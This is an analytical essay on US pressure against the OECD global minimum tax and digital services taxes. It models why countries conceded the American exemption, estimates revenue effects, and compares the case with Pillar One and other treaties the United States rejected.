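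Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Each country earns $1 billion a year from its tax and would lose $4 billion to retaliation, so it keeps the tax only if it thinks the probability of retaliation, *p*, is below 25%. Other governments don't know how much the US government would value punishing a country, counting revenue, votes at home and a reputation for carrying out threats. They think any value from zero to $2.5 billion per country is equally likely. Punishing one country alone costs Washington $0.5 billion, and the cost per country rises in equal steps to $2 billion if there are ten targets. Washington retaliates when the value exceeds the cost, so *p* = 1 − cost ÷ 2.5, with the cost per country in billions of dollars.

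| Countries that keep the tax | Cost to Washington per country | Chance of retaliation | Expected loss per country | Better choice for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 billion | 80% | $3.20 billion | Drop the tax |
| 5 | $1.17 billion | 53% | $2.13 billion | Drop the tax |
| 9 | $1.83 billion | 27% | $1.07 billion | Drop the tax |
| 10 | $2.00 billion | 20% | $0.80 billion | Keep the tax |

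Ten countries together hold out, though any one of them would give in on its own. But the bloc is fragile, because if one country leaves, the other nine are better off leaving too. One member with more to lose than the rest is enough to break it up. If that country stands to lose $10 billion instead of $4 billion, its expected loss is $2 billion even inside the full bloc, which is more than its tax brings in. It would need at least $1 billion to stay. The other nine could pay that, since they are together $1.8 billion better off if the bloc holds, but they would still have to agree on who pays.

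ICRICT makes the same case for solidarity without calculations. It argues that the more American companies depend on a partner country, the less Washington can coerce that country without harming those companies. There were at least 30 minimum tax countries, and they supplied most of the foreign investment in the United States. By ICRICT's reasoning they were in a strong position, but they gave in.

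Several explanations fit the model. *R* may have been small, because domestic top-up taxes were already collecting much of what the backstop was meant to collect. *L* may have been larger than Section 899 suggests, because governments also feared tariffs. And *p* may have been high despite the number of targets, because the measure was automatic. A president can decide not to carry out a threat that turns out to be expensive, but the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, worried that the House bill would force retaliation even when a pause to negotiate would be wiser. Rolfes and colleagues were less sure that it would, since the Treasury might have been able to avoid retaliating by using its power to write exceptions.

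A threat works only if giving in makes the target safer, which matters a good deal for what happened in 2026. Strictly, *p* should be the amount by which dropping the tax lowers the chance of punishment. Suppose the lone country in the table expects an 80% chance of retaliation if it keeps its tax, and a 60% chance of similar punishment on some other pretext if it drops the tax. Giving in then lowers its expected loss by only 20% of $4 billion, or $0.8 billion. This is less than the tax is worth, so the country should keep it.

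### Digital services taxes under the same pressure

Digital services taxes make a useful comparison because Washington has objected to them for years and has used much the same threats.

| Tax | Rate when introduced | Revenue in 2025 | American pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | Ottawa halted collection | Trump broke off trade talks | Ottawa withdrew the tax in June 2025 |
| India | 2% on e-commerce, 6% on online advertising | Delhi ended both levies | Trade complaints and tariffs | Delhi scrapped one in 2024 and the other in 2025 |
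| Britain | 2% | $1.25 billion | Section 899, tariff threats | Still in force |
| France | 3% | $875 million | Section 899, tariff threats | Still in force |
| Italy | 3% | $720 million | Section 899, tariff threats | Still in force, on more companies |
| Spain | 3% | $463 million | Section 899, tariff threats | Still in force |
| Austria | 5% on online advertising | $155 million | Section 899, tariff threats | Still in force |
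| EU levy (proposed) | 3% | None yet; forecast at €5.9 billion a year | 100% tariff threat, State Department opposition | Undecided |

Canada is the clearest success for coercion. On 27 June 2025 Trump announced an end to trade negotiations, apparently over the digital tax, which Canada was due to start collecting three days later. Within days the Canadian government stopped collection and promised to rescind the tax. According to EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax* (2025), the government said it did this to help the trade talks. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States and was bargaining alone, so it seems to fit the top row of the model. But the pressure that ended the tax was about trade, and it would have worked just as well without Section 899.

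India's case is less clear. India announced the end of its 2% levy in July 2024, while Biden was still president, and the trade press linked the decision to the OECD negotiations. It dropped its 6% levy in March 2025, when the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, cited uncertainty in the world economy. New Zealand withdrew a draft digital tax bill two months later. Rolfes and colleagues cite reports that connect the withdrawal partly to Section 899, which had not passed the Senate at that point.

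The European taxes stayed in place. Britain left its tax unchanged in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, and said only that the two countries would work on a digital trade agreement. Italy agreed with the United States in April 2025 that technology companies needed a "non-discriminatory environment", but kept its tax. It had abolished the tax's minimum for domestic revenue, so large groups with only modest digital revenue in Italy now pay too. Rolfes and colleagues thought this was probably an attempt to answer the charge of discrimination, and doubted that it could succeed while American companies paid most of the tax.

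The five European taxes raised a record $3.6 billion in 2025, up 20% on 2024, according to *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026). CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and wants Washington to retaliate, so it has no reason to understate the figures. Its country figures, however, add up to slightly less than $3.5 billion.

Trump escalated his threats on 26 June 2026. In a social media post quoted in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026), he complained that European countries were close to introducing digital taxes and promised an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that did so. The wording seems aimed at new taxes, but Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, took it to cover existing ones as well.

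The timing may have weakened the threat. A day earlier the EU had given final approval to a trade deal that capped most American tariffs on its exports at 15%, and Trump wrote that the new tariff would "supersede Trade Deals". A government that had just made concessions in return for a cap could reasonably doubt that further concessions would protect it from new tariffs. In July Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU over a different issue, the EU's fines on American technology companies, as reported in CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The EU refused to back down over digital taxes, and the national ones were still in force in late November.

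By then EU leaders were discussing a bigger digital tax, a 3% levy that António Costa, the president of the European Council, had proposed to help finance the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million in digital revenue in the EU would pay it on revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data. Peters (2026) complains in *Digital Services Tax*, another CCIA release, that they would pay it on top of the national taxes. After a summit on 26 November, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reported "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). The US State Department rejected the idea the same week. Negotiators aim to work on the necessary directive in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for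 2028-2034*, 2026).

The record fits the model only loosely. Britain is outside the EU and bargains alone, so under the model it should have given in as Canada did, but it had more than a billion dollars a year at stake and sells a much smaller share of its exports to the United States than Canada does. The record also leaves out taxes that governments quietly decided not to propose, and deterring those may be the threats' greatest success.

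When the US threatened to retaliate against two of their taxes, European governments seem to have given up the one that was worth less to them. In June 2025 a US bill would have punished Britain, France and Italy for both their undertaxed profits rules and their digital taxes. They agreed to stop applying the undertaxed profits rules to American groups but kept the digital taxes, which were bringing in money that their finance ministries had already counted. The undertaxed profits rule raises only the tax left over after other countries have collected theirs, and the countries that apply the rule share that remainder.

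### Other reasons to agree

The existing American minimum tax made that choice easier to defend. OECD members had promised in 2021 to consider how it could co-exist with the new rules. When the G7 deal emerged, the OECD official Achim Pross told Bloomberg Tax that governments had discussed co-existence before. Michael Plowgian, a former US negotiator, argued in the same report that if the American tax stayed roughly as it was, few companies would move their headquarters to the United States to escape the global minimum tax. If he is right, the exemption did less harm to other countries than its critics feared.

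But the American tax dates from 2017, and it won American groups no exemption in 2021, when it was as good a justification as in 2025. The tax act of July 2025 also made it less demanding than planned, with a rate higher than companies had been paying but lower than earlier law had scheduled for 2026. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *OBBBA International Tax Reforms* (2025) puts the revenue loss from this and a related break for exporters at $276 billion over ten years, about half of it from the minimum tax. Congress's own estimate of the total was $118 billion. The G7 governments knew that changes were coming, since their statement mentioned the Senate's draft. The American tax probably explains the form of the concession better than its timing.

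European doubts about the minimum tax also predate the House bill. In April 2025 the EU's rotating presidency circulated options for accommodating Washington, as Rolfes and colleagues recount. These included treating the American minimum tax as equivalent to an income inclusion rule, and extending the relief from the undertaxed profits rule or even abolishing that rule. The member states had not agreed on any of these, but some people in Brussels were looking for a way out before Section 899 appeared in the House bill. They may not have been acting freely, though, because Trump had already ordered a list of protective measures in January, and Jason Smith, the chair of the House tax committee, had introduced an early version of Section 899 soon afterwards.

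Worry about competitiveness does not explain the exemption well. A government that thought the minimum tax was hurting its companies would want relief for them, but the exemption relieved their American rivals and left those companies subject to all three rules. The 28 critical countries made this complaint, and China's delegation called special treatment for one country "a violation of the principle of fair competition", according to ICRICT. Worry about competitiveness helps to explain other parts of the same package, which gave every company simpler paperwork and more generous treatment of tax credits.

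The EU's rule that tax decisions need unanimity is harder to classify, because it can both help and hinder resistance to threats. It makes existing taxes difficult to remove, which should have helped the EU to refuse, but the directive's clause on safe harbours let the Commission avoid a new vote. Unanimity also makes new taxes difficult to adopt, which is a serious weakness here. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are all reluctant about the digital levy. Any one of them can block it. Ireland's EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, called damage to businesses' ability to compete "self-defeating" in *EU budget talks* (Euronews, 2026). In the model, one exposed member could weaken the bloc by leaving it, but unanimity lets that member prevent the bloc from forming.

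A veto can also isolate the country that uses it. The Inclusive Framework also decides by consensus, so in principle any of its 147 members could have blocked the exemption. But once most had agreed, the remaining objectors would have faced the blame for its failure, and any punishment, more or less alone. In a June 2025 statement carried by Capitol Releases, the Republican chairs of the two tax committees had promised to "take immediate action" if other countries walked away or delayed. By December only a handful of EU countries were holding out, and their position had shifted from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

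Most likely, American threats determined when the exemption came and how complete it was, but it was easy for other countries to concede because the backstop was worth little and the US already had a minimum tax. This is compatible with Kenney's argument that retaliation would have hurt the United States too much, which explains why the Trump administration took a negotiated exemption instead of passing Section 899 and waiting.

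### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Finance ministries must have estimated what the two rules would collect from American groups and what Section 899 or new tariffs would cost. If the expected revenue was trivial, the threat only had to win a small concession, and the exemption is weak evidence that Washington can break agreements that matter more to its partners. Large expected revenue would make the veto view much stronger. Records of what each government was willing to accept before January 2025 would also help show whether the threats mattered, because a country that already favoured an American exemption under Biden did not need a threat to persuade it.

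Another test will come when other countries apply for the same exemption in 2027 or 2028. If the members approve a country that meets the criteria with a comparable minimum tax but has no power to retaliate, they probably meant what they said about recognising equivalent systems. If they refuse, the American minimum tax will look more like a pretext for giving in to threats.

The EU levy will be harder to interpret. If it fails, Ireland's objections would be enough to explain the failure, and Ireland has its own reasons to object because many American technology companies have their European base there. Adoption would be more informative, because it would mean that 27 governments, each with a veto, had accepted the risk of a 100% tariff for €5.9 billion a year.

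## Whether the tax still binds American companies

American companies still owe the domestic top-up tax. Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard all paid extra tax in certain countries for 2025 to reach the 15% minimum, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026). The exemption came too late to reduce their taxes for that year. Their bills should shrink from 2026, but how much depends on which countries charge a domestic top-up tax and whether they keep charging it now that no other country would collect the money if they stopped.

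### Where American profits still face the tax

Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) checked the laws of 223 countries and territories in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* and found that the number with a domestic top-up tax rose from 35 in 2024 to 62 in 2026. Over the same period, the number with an income inclusion rule rose from 32 to 47, and the number with an undertaxed profits rule rose from none to 33. Bruegel's lower count of 46 domestic taxes came from the OECD's register of taxes that other members recognise. The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman joined that register in May 2026, four months after the exemption (EY, 2026).

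Another 155 jurisdictions have none of the three rules. Many of them, such as Mexico and Colombia, have ordinary corporate tax rates, so profits there seldom need a top-up. The gaps that matter are in tax havens. Koch and colleagues identified 22 havens, and 14 of them had a domestic top-up tax, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Jersey and the United Arab Emirates. The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Panama did not. Of the 14 jurisdictions that had a corporate tax rate of zero in 2021, only six had adopted a domestic top-up tax, so Bruegel's statement that most low-tax and no-tax jurisdictions have one is overstated. Bermuda has not adopted one either, but in 2025 it introduced an ordinary 15% corporate income tax for large multinationals, which has much the same effect.

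Where a country has the tax, the agreement "has already done its magic", as Tim Sarson of KPMG put it in Bloomberg Tax's *Global Minimum Tax Rule May Prevent US Edge Under G7 Deal* (2025). But American groups earn more than 40% of the profits in scope, by the estimate Michel cites, and software and patents are easy to move, so even a few islands without the tax could have a disproportionate effect.

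### What the tax raises with and without the exemption

The first information returns for the 37 jurisdictions whose rules began in 2024 were not due until 30 June 2026, according to *The OECD's May 2026 Pillar Two Guidance*. The early revenue estimates are therefore based on company accounts and models.

*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD paper published in July 2026, uses company accounts to compare groups just above the €750 million revenue threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. If both sets were on similar paths until 2024 and only the larger groups' tax rates then rose, the tax is the likely cause. The larger groups' effective rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the study found no fall in investment or employment. That implies tax revenue of €79–109 billion ($90–124 billion) in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts,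 Leigh Thomas of Reuters reports. The total is much less certain than the comparison, because a group with revenue of €800 million may not respond to the tax as Apple does.

The OECD also updated its model of the tax's long-run effects, comparing the current rules with a world in which no country had adopted them. OECD (2026) estimates that revenue will rise by 3.2% to 5.4% a year and that profit shifting will fall by 22.6% to 44.6%. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) puts this revenue at $91–155 billion and confirms that the model accounts for the American exemption and the new treatment of tax incentives.

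Before the exemption, the OECD projected that the minimum tax would raise $155–192 billion a year. About two-thirds would have come directly from top-up tax and the rest from companies shifting less profit, according to the tax news service Regfollower. The midpoint of the OECD's estimate has since fallen by about $50 billion, or 29%. The exemption explains only part of the drop, because the OECD also used newer data, changed its methods and took account of which countries had actually adopted the rules. Fair Tax Mark's *Latest analysis of impact of 15% Global Minimum Tax on large multinationals* notes that the OECD had earlier expected about 90% of groups in scope to face the tax by 2025.

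*A Blank Cheque?* (2025), by the British research group TaxWatch, tries to isolate the exemption's effect. TaxWatch used the OECD's aggregate figures for American groups' profits and taxes in about 108 countries to calculate how much more tax the groups would owe if their rate in each country were raised to 15%. On 2021 data this came to $60 billion. TaxWatch then excluded the countries likely to charge a domestic top-up tax, which left $27 billion. On these figures, a little over half of the top-up tax on American groups survives the exemption.

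| Estimate | Method | Does it allow for the exemption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, earlier projection | Model using 2017–2020 data | No | $155–192 billion a year |
| OECD, results for 2024 | Groups just above and below the threshold | No, the year came before it | $90–124 billion |
| OECD, 2026 projection | Updated model | Yes | $91–155 billion a year |
| TaxWatch | American groups' taxes by country, 2021 | It estimates the loss | $27 billion lost out of $60 billion |

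TaxWatch estimated the loss in 2026 at $40.5 billion, assuming that profits kept growing. It attributed $4.4–7 billion of this to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix together, although Amazon replied that it expected to owe no more than a "nominal" amount. TaxWatch left out the substance exclusion and the American minimum tax, and both omissions inflate its estimate.

Official estimates from two countries also suggest that TaxWatch's total of $40.5 billion is too high. Britain should be among the bigger losers, because American groups often own their foreign subsidiaries through British companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* explains. Britain's official forecaster puts the cost at £700 million a year, according to International Tax Review's *US pillar two side-by-side deal will cost UK £700m per year*. The Netherlands,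 another popular place for holding companies, expects to lose about €120 million, according to a government estimate that Milin and Georges cite in an article republished by MEXC. Together, the two losses come to about $1.1 billion, less than 3% of TaxWatch's total. The £700 million is still substantial for Britain, at roughly a third of the £2.2 billion a year that the government had expected from the whole minimum tax by 2027–28.

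Michel thinks the exemption cost even less than this. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he points out that the OECD's study of 2024 found smaller effects on American groups than on the full sample, which he takes as a sign that they were already paying enough. But 2024 was a poor year to look for an effect, because no country had an undertaxed profits rule in force and a temporary relief based on simplified reporting spared many companies the full calculation. Michel also reports that tax rates rose most for groups whose home country had an income inclusion rule, and concludes that countries could have managed with home-country taxes alone. The same result suggests that the income inclusion rule caused much of the first-year rise in tax rates, and American groups are now exempt from that rule.

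### Why a low-tax country would tax American profits

The American group in the earlier example has a subsidiary with no staff in a zero-tax country. If the subsidiary made a profit of $100 million while the backstop applied, the group owed $15 million no matter which government collected it, so a low rate no longer attracted the group. A country that refused to tax the profit left that money for other governments to collect.

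With the backstop off, the group's bill depends on the American minimum tax, which Congress renamed in 2025 but which is still GILTI in its essentials. Since 2026 it has charged 12.6% on a group's total foreign profit and given credit for 90% of foreign taxes. Leaving aside some limits on deductions and credits, the calculation is:

US minimum tax = 12.6% × foreign profit − 90% × foreign taxes, or zero if that is negative

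A group owes nothing more to the United States once its foreign taxes average 14%, because 90% of 14% is 12.6%. The table applies this to a group that earns its only foreign profit in the zero-tax country and to one that also earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%.

| Total tax on the $100 million in the zero-tax country | Country declines to tax, backstop on | Country declines to tax, backstop off | Country charges the top-up tax |
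|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no other foreign profit | $15 million | $12.6 million | $15 million |
| Group with another $100 million taxed at 28% | $15 million | Nothing | $15 million |

The American tax is a fair substitute for the backstop for the group with no other foreign profit. If the zero-tax country charges the group $15 million, the United States stops collecting its $12.6 million, so the group is only $2.4 million worse off. The country therefore has little reason to fear that the group will leave, and most of the money it collects would otherwise have gone to the US Treasury.

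The group with profits taxed at 28% owes the United States no minimum tax, because its $28 million of foreign tax is 14% of its $200 million of foreign profit. A top-up tax in the zero-tax country would cost it the full $15 million, which it could save by moving its patents to the Cayman Islands. The group owes no American minimum tax mainly because the United States averages profits and taxes across countries, rather than because the American rate is lower. Milin and Georges give an example with a 15% rate under both systems, in which a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and none in the other. The company owes another $10 if the tax authority averages the two countries, and $15 if the authority treats them separately.

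Defenders of the American system say it can be stricter than the global rules. The Tax Foundation notes that the American system has no substance exclusion, does not let companies carry losses forward and is less generous with foreign tax credits. An American manufacturer with factories in low-tax countries might well pay more under it. The defence is weaker for companies that hold patents in havens. Bloomberg Government's *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that applying the global rules in full would have raised little tax, because American companies typically exceed the minimum already. If that means they exceed it on average, they are in the same position as the group with profits taxed at 28%, which can hold untaxed profits in a haven without owing the United States anything more.

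The American rules could also become weaker. The exemption's conditions discourage Congress from loosening them, and other countries must be notified of changes in the law, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Deal Sparks Fear US Law Will Be Tougher to Change* (2026). But some changes don't need Congress, and Milin and Georges accuse the US Treasury of using regulations to weaken the separate 15% tax on large companies' book profits, one of the taxes that earned the United States its exemption.

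### Why a country cannot spare only American groups

A low-tax country might want to tax German and Korean groups, which would otherwise pay the tax to another country, and exempt American groups. The equal-treatment rule prevents this, because a country that broke it would lose qualified status for its tax. The members also agreed not to count discriminatory taxes towards a group's 15% minimum.

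If Jersey, for instance, taxed a German group's subsidiary but exempted an American competitor's, Germany could charge its own top-up tax on the same profit without crediting what the group had paid in Jersey. The German group would pay twice and have a strong reason to leave, so Jersey has to tax every large group or none of them.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly this favours keeping the tax. Suppose a haven earns fees and wages worth 1% of the profits that multinationals book there, and every American group would leave if it had to pay the top-up tax. Groups from elsewhere would stay, because they owe 15% wherever they go. Keeping the tax would raise 15% of the other groups' profits, while repealing it would save fees and wages worth 1% of the American groups' profits. The haven would therefore gain from repeal only if American profits were more than 15 times as large as everyone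 else's. If some American groups would stay and pay, the case for repeal is weaker still.

Because of the equal-treatment rule, the backstop on German and Korean groups also protects the tax on American ones. That protection is weakest in a haven that depends almost entirely on American business. The rule also does nothing to stop American groups from moving their profits to countries that never adopted the tax.

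A government could also try to collect the tax and quietly hand it back. The Inclusive Framework calls this "related benefits", and the OECD's package leaves it to peer review and continuing work. It will be hard to detect if a government returns the money through a general subsidy that suits the few companies that paid the tax.

### The cost to the United States

Other countries' domestic top-up taxes reduce American revenue because the United States gives companies credit for them. A congressional committee once estimated that the country could lose over $120 billion by 2033 if the rest of the world adopted the global rules in 2025, according to International Tax Review's *Global pillar two rollout could curb US tax revenue*. Bruegel says the revenue estimates for the reformed American minimum tax did not account for so many countries taxing profits before the United States does.

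The economists Sebastian Dyrda, Guangbin Hong, Muhammad Ali Sajid and Joseph Steinberg find damage beyond the lost revenue. Their July 2026 working paper, which Speck (2026) excerpts in *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, combines company-level evidence on the American tax cuts of 2017 with a model of the world economy. A multinational can use the same software or patent in all its subsidiaries at once. After the 2017 cuts, American companies invested more in such assets, and output also rose at their foreign subsidiaries. The model implies that taxes abroad also affect the American economy, with American GDP and tax revenue falling when low-tax countries charge top-up tax on American subsidiaries.

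This result counts against the consent view, which treats a tax on local profits as each country's own business. The paper concludes that "there is no such thing as a purely domestic corporate tax policy". The result also means that the United States accepted a real cost when it left the domestic top-up taxes alone, and a future administration could decide to stop accepting it.

Clausing proposes that the United States collect the money itself. Her June 2026 plan would have the country raise its main corporate tax rate to 27%, or 29.7% for the largest companies, tax nearly all foreign income at about 23% to 25%, and adopt the undertaxed profits rule. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that the whole plan would raise $4 trillion between 2030 and 2039.

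Her minimum tax would restore much of the incentive that the exemption removed, even if it averaged foreign taxes across countries. At a rate of 23% with full credit for foreign taxes, the group with no other foreign profit would owe $23 million in total on its profits in the zero-tax country, and the group with profits taxed at 28% would owe $18 million. Those totals would be the same whether or not the zero-tax country took its $15 million first, so it could again tax the profits without driving companies away. But Congress would have to pass all this, and the current Congress has gone in the opposite direction.

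### What low-tax countries have done so far

The windfalls that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect depend on companies staying. Charles Parkinson, who leads Guernsey's treasury, told the Financial Times, in an article Speck quotes, that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the increase. That is encouraging for the survival view, although 10% of companies could hold much more than 10% of the profits. John Vella, an Oxford tax specialist, expects the effects to become clear only over the next few years, because companies want to see how the rules settle. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies that are already restructuring around the tax while complying with it.

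Governments have meanwhile been competing less through tax rates and more through credits and subsidies. Koch and colleagues find that the long decline in headline corporate tax rates appears to have slowed since 2021, but that low-tax countries are designing incentives to fit the new rules. Ireland, which is also profiting from the minimum tax, was planning further changes to its research credit and intellectual property incentives in October 2026.

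The form of the incentive makes a large difference. Imagine a company with a profit of 100 that pays tax of 15 and receives government support worth 5:

- As an ordinary tax break, the support cuts the company's tax to 10. Its effective rate falls to 10%, and the top-up tax takes back the whole 5.
- As a refundable credit, which the government pays in cash if the company owes too little tax, the support counts as income. The effective rate is 15 ÷ 105, or 14.3%. The top-up is only 0.75, so the company keeps 4.25.
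- As one of the incentives that the January package newly protects, the support counts as if the company had paid it in tax. The effective rate stays at 15% and the company keeps all 5.

The newly protected incentives must relate to spending or production, and their caps leave nothing for a shell company that has a patent but no employees. The incentives help countries compete for laboratories and factories more than for profits that companies merely report there. This competition is less harmful, but it is expensive for poor countries.

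Koch and colleagues also examined whether countries adopt domestic top-up taxes because of what others do. Among 104 countries, those whose biggest foreign investors had adopted the income inclusion rule were more likely to have such a tax. If the share of a country's main investors with that rule was 10 percentage points higher, its probability of having the tax was 7.7 points higher. They found no similar pattern for the undertaxed profits rule. The correlation may partly reflect European countries that trade with one another and follow the same directive. Still, it fits the incentive argument, and it implies that a country with mostly American investors now has less reason to adopt the tax.

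Adoption of all three rules rose between 2024 and 2026, and the figures show little outright retreat. Delay is more common. Five EU members with few large corporate groups have used an option to postpone the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, and China and India have taken no substantive steps to adopt the tax. In a 2025 policy brief, ZEW, a German economic research institute, reported that some EU governments were reconsidering the tax. ZEW urged the EU to suspend it, arguing that it put European companies at a disadvantage.

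Other countries could instead ask for what the United States got. Brazil already has, according to a news report that Koch and colleagues cite, but as of July 2026 only the United States had the exemption. IBFD's *The Two Sides of the Story* (2026) reports that in early 2026 no country had even the lesser exemption for domestic profits. Each new exemption would reduce the number of groups that owe the 15% wherever they operate. In the invented example, taxes from those groups make it worthwhile for a haven to keep the top-up tax even if the Americans leave. Exempting Brazil alone would hardly matter, but exempting China and India as well might.

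### What the 2029 review would have to find

The most useful comparison would be between American and other multinational companies in countries that have no top-up tax. Both had reason to avoid booking profits there before 2026, but since then only the American companies have been exempt from the backstop. If American companies' profits in the Cayman Islands and Panama grow much faster than those of German and Korean companies, the exemption is the likely cause.

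The data may arrive too late for a review in 2029 to measure the exemption's effects. The OECD's published totals for American groups ran only to 2021 when TaxWatch used them in November 2025. With the same four-year delay, the review would have figures only up to 2025, the last year before the exemption. Governments receive individual companies' reports sooner, so the reviewers could use more recent data if members shared those reports, but outsiders would struggle to check the result. Romania already requires multinationals to publish figures for each country, but TaxWatch cites a finding that only 42% of the American groups' reports there included them. The local subsidiaries of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft all stated that their parent companies had not supplied the information.

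For the survival view to be right, the review would have to find that the 14 havens still charged the tax without handing it back, and that American profits had not moved in significant amounts to places without it. The view could still be right if Britain and the Netherlands lost some revenue, since its supporters never claimed that the exemption cost governments nothing.

A fall in revenue would not be enough to confirm the veto view, which also predicts that American groups will shift profits to untaxed countries, that havens will repeal or refund their taxes to win back those profits, and that the other members will see this happening and leave the exemption in place.

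The hardest test of the consent view is in havens where nearly all the multinational profit is American. If a tax lasts because it applies only within a country's borders, it should last there too, even with almost no backstop. If domestic taxes survived only in places with plenty of German and Korean business, that would suggest the backstop is still keeping them in place.

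## How other agreements fared when the United States refused

The minimum tax is a single case, so this section compares it with other agreements that the United States rejected, left or threatened to leave. The closest comparison is Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 tax deal. The same governments negotiated both in the same forum, but the minimum tax took effect without the United States, while Pillar One has never taken effect.

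### Why Pillar One could not start without the United States

Suppose Pillar One applied to an American group with revenue of €30 billion and a profit of €9 billion. Its profit above a 10% margin is €6 billion, and a quarter of that, €1.5 billion, would become taxable in the countries where its customers are. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax roughly €150 million of that profit.

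Tax treaties generally stop a country such as France from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has an office or other fixed base there. The profit is also already taxable elsewhere, often in the United States, so another government has to give up some tax to prevent the company from being taxed twice. Tax Notes cited both problems early on as reasons for a new multilateral treaty. France cannot unilaterally rewrite its tax treaty with the United States, and it cannot grant relief from American tax. The minimum tax needed neither a treaty change nor relief from another country's tax, because each country charges it under its own law on companies that are already its taxpayers.

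The negotiators built this dependence into the treaty's conditions for taking effect. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, published in 2023, requires at least 30 states to ratify, and those states must hold at least 600 points between them. The points reflect each country's share of the parent companies of the groups covered, out of a thousand. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and Britain 49. Thirteen others share 226, and every remaining country has none. So if every country except the United States ratified, the total would be

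94 + 88 + 56 + 49 + 226 = 513

Without the United States, the other countries fall 87 points short of the 600 needed. The United States, France, Britain and Belgium together have exactly 600, and the other 26 ratifications could come from countries with no points. Only the United States can block the agreement alone. If China and Hong Kong both stayed out, the rest would still have 817 points.

Once states with 600 points had ratified the treaty, they would still have to meet to choose a start date. That decision also needs 600 points, which gives the United States another veto. The United States could also end the treaty later, because any party may leave after five years and the treaty terminates if a departure takes the remaining members below 550 points. The parties would update the points from time to time, so the American veto could lapse if fewer of the largest groups had American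 parent companies. But the treaty would first have to get through the US Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds majority, as OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* pointed out.

The formula has never taken effect. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump rejected the whole deal, the chairs of the Inclusive Framework were still listing open issues in the text, according to EY's *Pillar One Update from Co-chairs of Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025). Meanwhile, 17 jurisdictions had introduced their own digital services taxes or similar levies by 2024, according to Mitikj and Stojkoski's *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026).

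Negotiators do not have to set the threshold this high. The table compares Pillar One with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, and with two climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

| Treaty | Share needed to take effect | American share | Most the others could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | 600 points, from 30 states | 486 points | 513 points |
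| Trans-Pacific Partnership | 85% of members' combined GDP, from six states | About 60% | About 40% |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 CO₂ emissions, from 55 states | About 36% | About 64% |
| Paris Agreement | 55% of global emissions, from 55 states | About 18% | About 82% |

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but it took effect in 2005, once Russia had ratified it. The Trans-Pacific Partnership could not take effect as written without the United States, so the other members rewrote it.

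Governments could try to do the same with Pillar One, and lowering the threshold from 600 points to 500 would be easy. But a treaty without the United States would leave out nearly half the groups it was written for, and France would still have its old tax treaty with the United States. The United States would therefore have had a veto even without the 600-point threshold.

### Five other refusals

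**The Universal Postal Union** sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) traces it to a congress of 22 countries in 1874, and notes a long-standing tension between its rule of one country, one vote and disputes over "terminal dues", the fees that the sending country's postal service pays the one that delivers. American officials complained that low fees let Chinese sellers post small parcels to the United States more cheaply than American sellers could. In October 2018 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that it would leave. In September 2019 an emergency congress agreed that countries receiving more than 75,000 tonnes of foreign letters and small packets a year could set their own fees from July 2020, with other countries following later and more gradually. The United States then stayed in the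 union. The threshold was written in general terms but suited the United States particularly well, much like the tests for the side-by-side exemption.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017, before the agreement had taken effect. The other 11 countries suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property rules that the United States had insisted on, and dropped the GDP threshold for entry into force. Their version took effect in December 2018, and Britain joined in 2024. Japan and Australia benefit from lower tariffs on each other's goods whether or not the United States takes part. But the agreement no longer offered better access to the American market, which had been the main attraction for several of the 11.

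The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in November 2020 and, after rejoining under Biden, in January 2026. No other country followed the first time. Each member sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, so the others had nothing to enforce against the United States and little to renegotiate. The annual climate talks have continued, but the November 2026 summit in Turkey ended without an overarching political agreement, as Das (2026) reported in *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The American exit alone does not explain this, because the EU and others rejected the final text, according to Euronews' *COP31 climate talks fail after EU and others reject final deal* (2026).

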